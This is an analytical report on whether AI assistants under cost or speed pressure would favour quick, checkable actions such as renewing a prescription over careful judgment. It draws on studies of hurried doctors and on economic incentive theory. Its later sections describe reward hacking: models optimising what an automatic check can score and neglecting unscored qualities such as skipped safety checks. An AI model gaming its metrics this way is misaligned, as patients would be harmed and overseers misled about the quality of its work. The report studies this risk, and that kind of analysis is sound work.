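# Would AI assistants under throughput pressure default to easily automated actions over judgment?

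## What the question means

Throughput pressure is any limit or incentive that rewards finishing more cases per hour or per dollar. Doctors who are short of time more often choose whatever closes a visit quickly, though the effect is modest and not uniform. AI assistants also work under throughput pressure, because the businesses that run them pay for the computation each task uses. The question is whether the assistants would respond similarly, favoring actions that are quick to carry out and easy to confirm over slower work that needs judgment.

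### A renewal with an overdue test

For example, a patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for several years might ask for another three months' supply when the yearly kidney test is four months overdue. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, which can raise potassium in the blood and lower the kidneys' filtering rate. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service therefore calls for annual tests of sodium, potassium and kidney function for stable patients who take these drugs for high blood pressure. Only an abnormal result can change the treatment. If a patient with chronic kidney disease has a potassium level of 6.0 mmol/L or more, the advice is to stop any other drugs that may be raising potassium, then stop the ACE inhibitor, and to consult a specialist.

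Renewing takes seconds and leaves a clear record that the request was received, the drug matched and the prescription sent. The alternatives take longer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that pharmacy dispensing data do not reliably include kidney results, so finding out whether another clinic has already done the test means opening a second set of records. The prescriber could also order the test, ask whether the patient has started taking ibuprofen (which can harm the kidneys), or change the drug. A middle course is to prescribe a shorter supply, as one English practice tells patients in *Repeat prescriptions* it will do when it struggles to arrange an overdue review. The quality of this work is hard to score because whether a question was worth asking depends partly on what the patient would have answered.

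Refusing outright is also risky, because blood pressure can rise when the pills run out. Finnish doctors who were observed and interviewed for *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues, 2021) described weighing whether to renew without the monitoring or leave the patient without the medicine.

*Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,968 requests for blood-pressure drugs at two Mayo Clinic sites, where new software showed prescribers which checks were out of date. Only 46% of the requests had all their monitoring in order, yet clinicians approved 90%. Even if they approved every complete request, they also approved at least 8,700 incomplete ones, or about four in five. These approvals were not necessarily hasty, because the missing item could be a blood-pressure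 reading rather than a blood test, and the project team had told doctors that they did not have to act on a red mark. Matulis and colleagues suggest time constraints as a possible explanation but did not measure them.

The default action is the option that closes a case with the least time and effort in a given workflow. Here it is renewal, but it would be different if the software offered the blood test in one click and the renewal in six. Judgment means weighing the particulars of a case, and it may end in acting, waiting, explaining, asking or refusing. It can therefore end in a renewal too. A doctor who looks up the kidney result, finds it normal and renews writes much the same prescription as a doctor who never looked, so you can tell almost nothing from a single renewal about how the doctor reached it.

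Escalation is passing a case to a human instead of deciding it. Abstention is not taking an available action because it is unwarranted or the information is insufficient. Both are usually the cautious choice, but escalation can also become a default action. If handing requests to a doctor is the easiest way for an assistant to clear its list, an assistant under pressure might hand over everything, including requests it could have settled well.

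### Quick, checkable and low-value

Describing the worry as "AI will do the quick, low-value thing" conflates three properties that need not occur together. An action is quick if it takes the person or system handling the case little time. It is checkable if a program can confirm the result or a person can confirm it at a glance, as with "order placed" or, in software work, "tests passed". It is low-value care if it is unlikely to help the patient enough to justify its harm or cost.

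A vaccination that is due is quick, checkable and valuable. An early scan for ordinary back pain is also checkable, and it is quick for the doctor, who only has to fill in a form. But Healio's *Low-value care can be dangerous to patients* (2024) lists such scans among the most common low-value services, since most back pain gets better by itself or with conservative treatment. One of the Canadian physicians interviewed for Embrett and Randall's *Physician perspectives on Choosing Wisely Canada* (2018) described handing over an MRI form on a crowded day to "get it done and move along".

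Explaining to someone with a cold why an antibiotic would not help is slow, and no program can easily confirm that it went well, but it can spare the patient a useless drug and its side effects.

In these three examples, the quick actions are also easy to check, but an action can be one without the other. A casual "nothing to worry about" takes two seconds, and nobody can tell from the record whether it was sound. A 24-hour blood-pressure recording delays the decision by a day or more but produces numbers anyone can read.

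| Action | Quick? | Checkable? | Valuable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination that is due | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early scan for ordinary back pain | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Talk about why a cold needs no antibiotic | No | No | Yes |
| Reassurance without an examination | Yes | No | Depends on the case |
| 24-hour recording to settle a doubtful diagnosis | No | Yes | Yes |

The distinctions matter because different pressures favor different properties. A time limit favors quick actions, whether or not anyone can check them, while an automatic grader favors checkable actions, even slow ones. Neither favors low-value actions as such. A bias toward default actions does harm only where the default is wrong. An assistant that responded to a long queue by giving more overdue vaccinations would be showing this bias, and its patients would be better off.

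### Where speed can press on an agent

The assistants in question are built on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text and produce their output one small piece, or token, at a time. Each token requires a separate run through the model, so longer reasoning takes more time and costs more money.

An agent is such a model when it takes actions through software tools over several steps, rather than only answering a question. In a finance example from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent can place the trades for an investment strategy that a language model could only describe. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, set the minimum at three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. An agent takes in the situation, reasons, acts and observes the result, and it repeats this loop "until a goal is achieved or a budget is exhausted"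 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

Both stopping points matter for the renewal. An agent might open the request, read the medication list, look for the kidney result, and then renew, ask or escalate. Each check takes another turn of the loop. If the goal is only "process this request", renewing achieves it at once. The loop may also end before the agent reaches the laboratory results if the budget is small. Pressure for speed can affect this process in four places.

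Developers train models partly by rewarding good outcomes, often with verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes. Such a check can confirm that an agent sent a prescription much more easily than it can confirm that holding the prescription back was wise. If training also rewarded short solutions, the model would learn habits that could appear even when nobody was in a hurry.

**Token budgets and effort settings.** A token budget caps how much text a model may produce, including its reasoning, before it must answer. An effort setting is looser. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude AI models, describes five levels that trade thoroughness against speed and cost, and says that models make fewer tool calls and reason less at lower levels. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for high-volume work, the guide warns that the lowest level makes the model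 more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check in long agent tasks. A model that skips a check could miss an overdue kidney test. The demand for such settings is commercial. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle*, reported that business customers were increasingly concerned about their AI bills.

Low effort need not favor the default action, though. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that Anthropic trains its models in how to behave at each effort level, and that at lower effort Claude would sooner ask the user for context than spend tokens working something out. That guidance is about programming, but if it carried over to medicine, a hurried agent might ask the patient about the missing test more often, whereas the worry is that it would ask less often.

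**Instructions.** Whoever sets up an agent can tell it to be quick. OpenAI's *GPT 5 prompting guide*, written for the company's 2025 model, includes a sample instruction to give a correct answer as fast as possible, "even if it might not be fully correct", and normally to make at most two tool calls. For the renewal, an agent could use one call to read the medication list and the other to send the prescription, leaving none for the kidney result. The sample also allows an agent that needs more time to report its open questions and ask the user whether to go on.

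Throughput pressure can come from the operator, the organization that runs the agent, which may set targets such as the number of cases closed. For example, Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which covers a pilot of AI prescription renewal, includes the approval rate and the time from request to pharmacy among its benchmarks, as well as agreement with physicians. A benchmark creates pressure only when someone gains by improving it. Even then, the pressure reaches the agent indirectly, when the operator rewrites the instructions, lowers the effort setting, or keeps whichever version clears the queue fastest.

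An agent does not have to feel hurried to be under throughput pressure. *Agentic Pressure* (2026), which covers pressure on agents more broadly, treats it as a property of the situation in which the agent decides, and explicitly not as a psychological state. It also argues that pressure accumulates over a task, so two agents running on the same model can face different amounts of it. The fortieth renewal in a long session may not be equivalent to the first, even if the two requests are identical.

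### The hypothesis

The claim at issue is that, holding the case fixed, more throughput pressure raises the share of default actions where judgment calls for something else. To make this exact, take a set of cases in which a careful expert with enough time would not choose the default. Let W(p) be the share of those cases in which the agent takes the default anyway, at pressure p. The hypothesis predicts

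W(high pressure) > W(low pressure).

The claim is false if W stays flat, or if W falls because a hurried agent asks or escalates more. Holding the case fixed means keeping the patient, the record and the available options the same. When the pressure comes from budgets, instructions or targets, the model must also stay the same. Testing pressure from training requires comparing two models that differ, as nearly as possible, only in what their training rewarded.

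People could mistake two other patterns for this one. An agent might lean toward acting all the time, renewing too readily whether or not it is busy. That would be a fault, but pressure would not be the cause. Or pressure might make the agent worse at everything, so that it also holds up renewals that were fine. W would rise in that case too, but because of general error rather than a bias toward acting.

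Suppose an agent handles 200 requests. It should renew 100 of them, but should not renew the other 100 as they stand.

| Pattern | Right to renew: renewals, unhurried → hurried | Wrong to renew: renewals, unhurried → hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the default | 95 → 97 | 10 → 30 |
| Constant lean toward acting | 99 → 99 | 40 → 40 |
| General rise in errors | 95 → 75 | 10 → 30 |
| More caution under pressure | 95 → 80 | 10 → 5 |

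The first and third rows have the same right-hand column and differ only in the requests that deserved renewal, so the hypothesis needs a second condition, that the rise in wrong renewals must not come with a matching loss of right ones. The first row can be pictured as a drop in the decision threshold, which is how strong the case for an action must look before the doctor or model takes it. A lower threshold increases renewals in both columns. A real agent could both shift its threshold and make more mistakes.

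A rise in W would not show whether the agent had done anything wrong. W is based on what a careful expert would do with enough time, but each extra minute or unit of computation spent on one case could have been useful elsewhere. If chasing one patient's kidney result means that three others run out of their pills over the weekend, renewing the prescription now and testing next week may be better.

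## What time limits do to doctors' decisions

Doctors have long worked under throughput pressure. Researchers have measured it by visit length, how late a visit starts, doctors' own reports and unexpected changes to the day's schedule. Because researchers can rarely assign time pressure at random, most have compared hurried visits with unhurried ones, which may also have differed in other ways.

A hurried doctor might prescribe an antibiotic to a patient with a cold who hopes for one, because refusing takes longer and may start an argument. *Context and general practitioner decision-making*, a review of research on antibiotic prescribing by general practitioners (family doctors), cites several studies in support of the view that time constraints increase prescribing, partly because a prescription can end the consultation. It cites only one study against that view. But the review found conflicting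 evidence on whether longer consultations would help.

### Antibiotics and the length of the visit

*Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2023) used the electronic records of 8.1 million visits to 8,091 American primary care doctors in 2017. The software logged when a doctor opened and closed the examination, which gave the length of each visit. A doctor who always works fast may also always prescribe freely, so the researchers compared each doctor's shorter visits with the same doctor's longer ones. They also adjusted for the patient's age, insurance and chronic conditions, the number of diagnoses and the scheduled length of the visit.

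Of 222,667 visits for upper respiratory infections such as colds, 55.7% ended with an inappropriate antibiotic prescription. That share fell by 0.11 percentage points for each extra minute the visit lasted. The researchers also looked at patients in pain who received an opioid together with a benzodiazepine (a sedative that is risky to combine with opioids), and at drugs that the American Geriatrics Society advises older adults to avoid. Multiplying each per-minute change by ten gives the effect of ten more minutes, if the relationship is causal and holds steady over that range.

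| Prescription | Share of relevant visits | Change per extra minute | With ten more minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate antibiotic for a respiratory infection | 55.7% | −0.11 points | 54.6% |
| Opioid with a benzodiazepine | 3.4% | −0.01 points | 3.3% |
| Drug that older adults should avoid | 1.1% | +0.004 points | 1.14% |

An extra ten minutes is a large increase for doctors who typically spend about 19 minutes with each patient, and it would prevent only about one in fifty inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. Adding it to every respiratory visit in the sample would take about 37,000 hours and prevent about 2,400 prescriptions, or one for every 15 hours of a doctor's time, so a clinic is unlikely to lengthen its visits for that reason alone.

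The result for older adults' drugs is the opposite, but the difference is small, at four more prescriptions per 10,000 visits. Neprash and colleagues suggest that extra time in a respiratory visit is spent on the infection, since the patient usually has nothing else to discuss, whereas extra time with an older patient may be spent on some other problem. They add that many of the drugs in the other two groups may have been refills, which take less time than discussing whether to stop the drug.

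A weakness of this design is that the length of a visit partly depends on what the doctor decides. A doctor may finish early because they prescribed an antibiotic, rather than prescribe it because the visit was short. That would still suggest that prescribing is the quick option, but not that hurried doctors choose it more often. In a longer visit, a doctor who wants to prescribe may also have time to record a different diagnosis that justifies the antibiotic. The visit would then drop out of the count, which would make longer visits look better than they were.

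Prescribing antibiotics may not save much time. Shapiro and colleagues examined 9,698 American visits for acute respiratory infections in *Infection Control & Hospital Epidemiology*. Office visits averaged 20.1 minutes without an antibiotic prescription and 19.8 minutes with one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. But these averages cover different patients. If sicker patients needed both a longer examination and an antibiotic, the comparison would understate the time a prescription saves in an ordinary cold.

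Time pressure could also affect which antibiotic a doctor picks. Broad-spectrum antibiotics work against many kinds of bacteria, so a GP can prescribe one without a laboratory test. A narrow-spectrum drug often requires a test, and sometimes the doctor has to negotiate with a patient who wants treatment now. Health authorities prefer narrow-spectrum drugs because heavy use of broad-spectrum ones helps bacteria become resistant, and much of the resulting harm falls on other people.

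In *Physicians under Pressure*, Allen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2022) used a formal model of doctors' effort to predict that pressure would shift prescribing toward broad-spectrum antibiotics. They tested this by matching surveys of English GPs between 2010 and 2017 with their practices' prescribing records, and compared each GP's more pressured years with less pressured ones. Averaged over six measures of pressure, the broad-spectrum share of antibiotics was 0.29 percentage points higher when a GP reported being under pressure, which is 6.4% of the 2017 average share of about 4.5%.

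In this study, one GP per practice reported how much pressure they felt, but the prescriptions came from the whole practice. The link between pressure and prescribing disappears in practices with more than ten GPs, where one GP's answers are least representative of the others. Insufficient time, the survey item closest to throughput pressure, was associated with an increase of 0.19 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demands from patients (0.63 points) and a practice's search for a new GP (0.35 points) had stronger links, though each passed only a lenient statistical test.

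Nationally, the broad-spectrum share fell from 8% to 4% over the same years, while the proportion of GPs reporting considerable or high pressure from patients' demands rose from 65% to 84%. Something else, presumably the official effort against antibiotic resistance, lowered the share by much more than pressure may have raised it.

### Separating time pressure from fatigue

A change in doctors' prescribing between morning and evening could come from time pressure or fatigue, since both tend to build up over a working day. Time pressure leaves a doctor too little time for the current patient, while fatigue from earlier work can affect a decision even when there is plenty of time. The difference matters for AI because language models do not get tired in the way doctors do, so a pattern caused entirely by fatigue would give little reason to expect the same of an AI assistant.

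Neprash and Barnett (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*, studied 678,319 appointments with 5,603 American primary care doctors, all for patients with a newly recorded painful condition and no recorded opioid prescription in the past year. They compared each doctor's appointments with one another and found that opioid prescribing rose from 4.0% in the first three appointments of the day to 5.3% in the 19th to 21st. If the early rate had held all day, these doctors would have written 4,459 fewer opioid prescriptions, or about one in seven of the total.

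That comparison cannot separate time pressure from fatigue. The researchers also compared appointments by how late they began, controlling for the hour of the day, which helps separate the two. Doctors prescribed opioids in 4.4% of appointments that started less than ten minutes late and in 5.2% of those that started at least an hour late.

The control allows a comparison between, for example, two appointments that the same doctor begins between three and four in the afternoon, one on time and the other an hour behind schedule. The doctor has been at work for about as long in both, so fatigue should be similar, but in the second, other patients are already overdue. A difference in the doctor's decisions is therefore more likely to come from time pressure.

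The effects of lateness and fatigue are not fully separated. Doctors often run late because earlier patients were difficult, which is also tiring, and a doctor who is an hour behind may have skipped a break. Still, the relative increase was 17% with lateness, against 33% over the whole day, and fatigue probably doesn't explain all of the increase with lateness.

Only opioid prescriptions rose as doctors ran later. Prescriptions for anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen stayed at about 14% of appointments, and referrals to physical therapy at about 7%. First prescriptions for statins and blood-pressure drugs, which do not treat pain, did not rise either. If hurried doctors simply treated more, at least some of these would have increased. Neprash and Barnett had expected opioid prescriptions to rise because refusing an opioid can disappoint the patient and explaining the alternatives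 takes time.

The records did not include the severity of the pain or the results of earlier treatment, so the researchers could not tell which prescriptions were inappropriate. Some of the late-day patients may have needed an opioid. The effect is also small compared with the very wide differences in opioid prescribing between doctors, hospitals and regions.

### When the low-value option is slow

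In the studies so far, the doubtful prescription was also, supposedly, the quicker option. A Swedish experiment separated doubtful care from speed. Roczniewska, Augustsson and colleagues (2025), in *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*, gave 593 primary care doctors short written cases about an unnamed medical practice. New guidelines advised against the practice and recommended doing nothing. The researchers systematically varied other details, including whether the patient strongly requested the practice, whether it took much of the doctor's time and whether it cost the clinic much. Each doctor read six cases and rated on a slider from 0% to 100% how likely they would be to use the practice.

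When each factor was considered separately, a patient's request raised the stated likelihood by 14 percentage points, the doctor's own good opinion of the practice raised it by 13, and low cost raised it by 11. Taking little time rather than a lot raised it by only 6 points, so time by itself mattered less than most of the other factors.

A patient's request raised the likelihood of a doctor using a quick practice by about 29 points, but had no effect when the practice was time-consuming. (The paper's abstract swaps the figures for quick and cheap practices by mistake.) This would fit with doctors giving in to patients largely when it is easy. Refusing takes effort, but so does a long procedure, so the doctor gains nothing by agreeing to one.

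Because the researchers assigned the details at random, either the details or chance must explain the differences in the doctors' answers. This is an advantage over the studies of medical records. But the doctors said what they thought they would do with imaginary patients, and the researchers recruited partly through Facebook groups and advertisements, so the sample may not be typical.

The experiment also varied how long the practice took rather than how rushed the doctor was. It therefore shows that doctors are less willing to choose a practice that takes more of their time, but it doesn't test what happens when they have less time. More pressure would plausibly lead to more of the low-value care that is quick and less of the low-value care that is slow. If so, a study that combined the two might find little overall effect.

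Roczniewska and colleagues mention a remedy that works on the same principle. A clinic can require doctors to record a reason before they provide a low-value service. This prompts them to reconsider and makes the service slower to provide, so leaving it out may become the quickest option. Clinics can thus change the default action without giving doctors more time.

### What hurried doctors leave out

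The best evidence on real visits comes from unplanned schedule changes. When patients miss appointments, cancel that morning or ask to be seen the same day, they change how much time the doctor has for everyone else. Patients who booked weeks earlier have no influence over these changes. Freedman and Golberstein (2017) explain in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Primary Care Physician Decision Making* that a study design based on such changes comes close to assigning time pressure at random to patients who booked in advance.

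*Docs with their eyes on the clock* (Freedman, Golberstein and colleagues, 2021) examines time pressure on doctors using the records of a large American health system. Under greater time pressure, doctors recorded fewer diagnoses per visit, and their patients had more follow-up care, both scheduled and unscheduled. The researchers also found some evidence that low-value care increased and that preventive care and opioid prescribing decreased.

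The increase in low-value care was small. According to Allen and colleagues, the largest rise in potentially inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in the scheduling study was 2.2% of the average rate. This is close to the 2% difference that ten minutes appeared to make in the records of 8.1 million visits, but the two studies measured time so differently that the agreement may be a coincidence.

The extra follow-up suggests that doctors also save time by postponing work. A doctor who deals with one complaint and asks the patient to come back about the others has ended the visit without settling the case. Neprash (2017), in *Better Late Than Never*, found a similar pattern using a different source of chance variation, the time at which the previous patient arrived. When that patient came late, the doctor started the next appointment late for reasons unconnected with the person now waiting.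 Doctors who had fallen behind cut appointments short, did fewer procedures and recorded fewer diagnoses, and their patients were more likely to return within two weeks. A clinic that counted only visits per hour would record both the short visit and the return as gains.

In preventive care, doctors can skip even quick actions. Studies that Neprash and Barnett cite found that influenza vaccination fell from 44% to 32% of patients over the day at one health center, and that orders for mammograms fell from 63.7% to 47.8%. The drop in flu shots is the opposite of what we would expect if doctors drifted toward quick, checkable actions as the day went on. Most patients have come about something else, so the doctor has to remember the vaccine, raise the subject and perhaps answer objections. Not mentioning it takes no time, so omission becomes the default. These studies compare times of day, so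 fatigue may explain some or all of the decline.

Shorter appointments do not always reduce preventive care. In Chicago Health's *An Upside of Shorter Appointments*, Northwestern University researcher David Liss described his team's comparison of doctors who booked 15- and 30-minute appointments with doctors who booked 20- and 40-minute ones. The team found no significant differences in cancer screening or pneumococcal vaccination. Patients of the doctors with shorter slots saw their primary care doctors more often and specialists less often, and Liss pointed out that shorter visits leave more openings. A doctor who routinely plans for 15-minute visits may also cope better than one who unexpectedly loses five minutes of a visit.

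The findings on opioids conflict more directly. In *The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing*, Matulis, Swanson and McCoy (2024) used 45,471 visits to five Mayo Clinic practices in Minnesota to test whether 15-minute appointments led to more opioid prescriptions than appointments of 30 minutes or longer. Among patients with acute pain who had not recently taken opioids, the odds of being prescribed one were 45% lower in the short appointments. For a patient with the group's average chance of 4.2%, this would mean a chance of about 2.4%. The researchers found no significant difference among patients with chronic pain or among those who had recently taken opioids.

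This is weak evidence that short appointments prevent opioid prescribing. Only 2.7% of the visits were that short, and the clinic's scheduling rules put patients with complicated illnesses, and most of those with muscle or joint problems, in longer slots. Patients in the short slots may therefore have needed opioids less. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically but thought some of the difference probably remained. The scheduled length is also a poor guide to how long a visit lasts. In the national records that Neprash and colleagues used, visits booked for 30 minutes lasted only four minutes longer than visits booked for ten.

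But the scheduling study does not have this problem, and it also found some evidence of fewer opioid prescriptions under pressure. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that prescribing an opioid is quick in some clinics and slow in others. Careful doctors may check a state database for the patient's earlier prescriptions, screen for the risk of addiction and discuss the alternatives. Done properly, these steps make starting an opioid one of the slowest options in a visit for pain, so a doctor in a hurry will avoid it, but it is one of the quickest if the doctor skips them. Matulis and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors without time for a long discussion of the risks may decide against starting the drug. Nobody has tested whether differences in these routines explain the conflicting results.

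### England's four-hour target

In all these studies doctors happened to be short of time, but in England the government set a time limit. From 2004, emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a requirement lowered to 95% in late 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target for the week was fined about $300 for each late patient, when the average payment for treating a patient was about $140. Departments installed screens that highlighted patients nearing the four-hour limit, and hired staff to track waiting times.

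The four-hour limit clearly affected when patients left. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), a visit was 2.5 times as likely to end in the ten minutes before the limit as in any other ten-minute period. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used this spike to estimate how the target affected treatment and survival, with data on 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013.

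Every hospital was subject to the target, and no one had kept systematic records of waiting times before it, so the researchers could not compare hospitals with and without it. Instead, they fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left after less than three hours or after more than six hours and 40 minutes, and used it to estimate how many would have left at each time in between if there were no deadline. The actual numbers rise above the curve just before four hours, which shows the deadline led to some patients leaving sooner than they otherwise would have.

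Admissions to the wards also jumped just before four hours, but part of that jump would have occurred even if no doctor had changed a decision. Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, and hospitals admit more of them anyway. When hospitals finish treating these patients in the emergency department just before the deadline instead of after it, the admission rate before the deadline rises. The researchers calculated the size of this effect and attributed the rest of the jump to doctors deciding differently.

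By this estimate, the target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and raised their chance of admission by about 12%. Doctors also ordered about 5% more tests, such as X-rays and blood tests, but gave no more treatment in the department. The researchers' 2019 draft suggests that doctors ordered an extra test where they might otherwise have watched the patient for longer. The added admissions raised costs by about 5% but involved little further care, and the draft describes them as placeholders that stopped the clock. This is the behavior that the hypothesis predicts, since doctors near the deadline took an action that ended the patient's measured time in the department.

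Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) puts the chance of dying within a year at 8.7% for affected patients, compared with 9% without the target, and estimates 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Two of the three authors worked at the institute.

The researchers attribute the fall in deaths to shorter waits rather than extra admissions, for two reasons. The illnesses with the largest cuts in waiting time also had the largest falls in deaths, although admissions for them had not risen more than for other illnesses. And when the wards were full, doctors could not admit patients so freely to meet the target, but it still reduced deaths by about as much. The gains were largest in conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where early treatment helps, and IFS reports none for several cancers,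 where a few minutes in an emergency department make little difference.

The result depends on the assumption that the target did not affect patients who would have left within three hours. That assumption would fail if doctors neglected these patients to move others out before the deadline, but Gruber and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. They also assumed that the patients moved up to meet the deadline resembled those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in how many had arrived by ambulance, but the patients moved up had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true reduction in deaths larger than the estimate. The estimate describes the effect of the deadline with staffing and equipment held constant, so it does not cover everything that changed in English hospitals after 2004.

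The emergency department target reduced waiting, which can itself be dangerous, but this doesn't show that hurrying doctors is generally good for patients. A shorter GP visit usually does nothing for the patient being seen, though it may help those still waiting. Allen and colleagues concede that the shift they found towards antibiotics might be worthwhile if the quicker prescription frees a GP to do more for other patients, but they cannot tell from their data whether it is.

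The English doctors apparently made some decisions worse and still saved lives, because the target distorted admissions but also shortened waits. Researchers would have to count both needless admissions and deaths to judge the target fairly, since either count alone would miss the benefit or the harm. Overall, the clinical evidence better fits a tendency to do whatever finishes a case fastest than a tendency to treat more. Depending on the setting, the fastest option can be prescribing an antibiotic, admitting the patient, booking a second appointment or not mentioning a vaccine. Whether patients are worse off depends on which option the doctor takes and who benefits from the time saved.

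## Three answers and the argument for each

When time is short, AI assistants might drift toward default actions, resist the drift, or respond differently depending on the workflow around them. A simple model can express all three possibilities. Let V be the value of an action, meaning the good it does, and let t be the time it takes. The price of time, λ, is the value given up elsewhere for each extra minute, or unit of computation, spent on the case. The doctor or assistant chooses the action with the highest

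V − λt.

### Putting a price on time

Suppose a patient with a cold asks for an antibiotic. Prescribing one takes six minutes and has a value of 4, for the patient's relief at getting something and the small chance that the infection is bacterial. Withholding the drug and explaining why it would not help takes twelve minutes and has a value of 7. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the choice changes with how much a minute is worth.

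| Price of time (λ) | Antibiotic: 4 − 6λ | Explaining: 7 − 12λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | Explaining |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | Explaining |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Antibiotic |

Explaining is worth 3 points more than prescribing the antibiotic but takes six minutes longer, so prescribing becomes the better choice once each minute deducts more than 3/6 = 0.5 points. A larger deduction always lowers the slower option's score more. Each increase of 0.1 points per minute takes 0.6 points off prescribing and 1.2 points off explaining.

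Switching from judgment to easily automated actions is a mistake only if the decision maker treats time as more valuable than it is, as an assistant might if it were told to hurry when nobody was waiting.

This is a simplified version of the model that Allen and colleagues used to predict how English GPs would prescribe. In their model, a doctor weighs the benefits of effort against its burden, and divides the effort between what the patient wants and what is best for society, which includes persuading the patient to accept it. Pressure increases the burden of both kinds of effort, but Allen and colleagues assume that the increase is larger for the socially better option, because testing and negotiation are slow. In V − λt, the larger increase follows directly from the longer time that option takes. Their model also allows pressure to weaken the doctor's concern for patients, but their prediction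 holds without that.

### What a metric leaves out

Now suppose the decision maker pursues a measured score instead of value itself. The metric might capture 90% of the antibiotic's value, since a prescription leaves a clear record, but only 40% of the explanation's. The measured values are then 3.6 and 2.8, and the antibiotic wins even at λ = 0.

Even with unlimited time, an assistant would choose the explanation only if the metric captured more than about 51% of its value. Speed and checkability are therefore separate causes, and either could affect an assistant without the other.

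They can also combine. If the metric captured 70% of the explanation's value, explaining would score 4.9 and come out ahead if time carried no penalty. But it would fall behind once λ passed about 0.22, rather than 0.5, so even a fairly good metric would make the assistant more sensitive to pressure.

The theory of rewarding only the measurable part of a job comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested. In the model, rewarding one task draws attention away from the others, so the reward should be weaker when the other tasks are harder to measure.

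Their first formal result concerns a builder whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. They suppose the job is worthless without courtesy and attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This depends on people doing a moderate amount of work without a bonus and dividing it as the employer asks.

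Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. A clinic might let a fast assistant renew prescriptions whose monitoring is complete and send the rest to a doctor or a slower assistant with no time target. Someone would still have to sort the requests correctly, and a hurried sorter could make the same mistakes.

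### Yes: the pressure reaches the model

The argument that AI assistants under throughput pressure would default to easily automated actions has three premises: models learn from the records of hurried doctors, developers reward them for checkable results, and businesses run them under cost limits. Different authors have argued for parts of this, and this report combines the parts into one argument.

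A model that learns to predict doctors' decisions will learn their bad decisions along with the good ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure patients' conditions and outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. If hurried doctors often gave antibiotics for colds, a model could learn that antibiotics usually follow a cough.

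However, Mullainathan and Obermeyer also showed how an algorithm can expose doctors' errors. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, they used one to predict patients' risk of heart attack, then compared doctors' testing decisions with what happened to the patients. Doctors tested some patients whose risk was predictably low and failed to test others whose risk was predictably high. An algorithm that learned from outcomes could improve on both kinds of decision.

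That method requires the outcome to appear in the medical record. A heart attack usually does, but most of the harm from a needless antibiotic falls on strangers who later catch a resistant infection, and no one can trace that harm back to the visit. For the quick decisions at issue here, a model can often learn only from what the doctor did.

A more basic weakness in the premise about records is that they rarely show how rushed the doctor was. A model that copied them would prescribe at the average doctor's rate however long its own queue was, so it would have a constant lean toward acting rather than a response to pressure. There is also little response to copy, because ten extra minutes made only a small difference to doctors' antibiotic prescribing. A model could still have learned from notes, novels and online discussions that busy people cut corners, and might do the same when its instructions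 mention a backlog.

The premise about checkable rewards is stronger. One of Paul Christiano's concerns in *What failure looks like* (2019) is that machine learning will improve people's ability to get what they can measure much more than their ability to get what they want. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check a solution in seconds, they can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions by quality.

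The decision to withhold a prescription has few of these properties. Experts may disagree about it, the patient takes days to recover, and most colds get better whatever the doctor does, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was right.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the concern into a theorem by applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI. They describe good work as a list of qualities, only some of which the evaluation scores, and suppose that the model has a limited amount of effort to divide among them. Each quality has a true importance w, and each scored quality also earns a reward r. Let g, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the score drives the model's behavior rather than the goal that its developers intended. The model then acts as if the importance of each quality were

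- g·r + (1 − g)·w if the evaluation scores it
- (1 − g)·w if it does not.

Whenever g is above zero and the evaluation omits something that matters, the unscored qualities lose weight relative to the scored ones and so receive too little effort.

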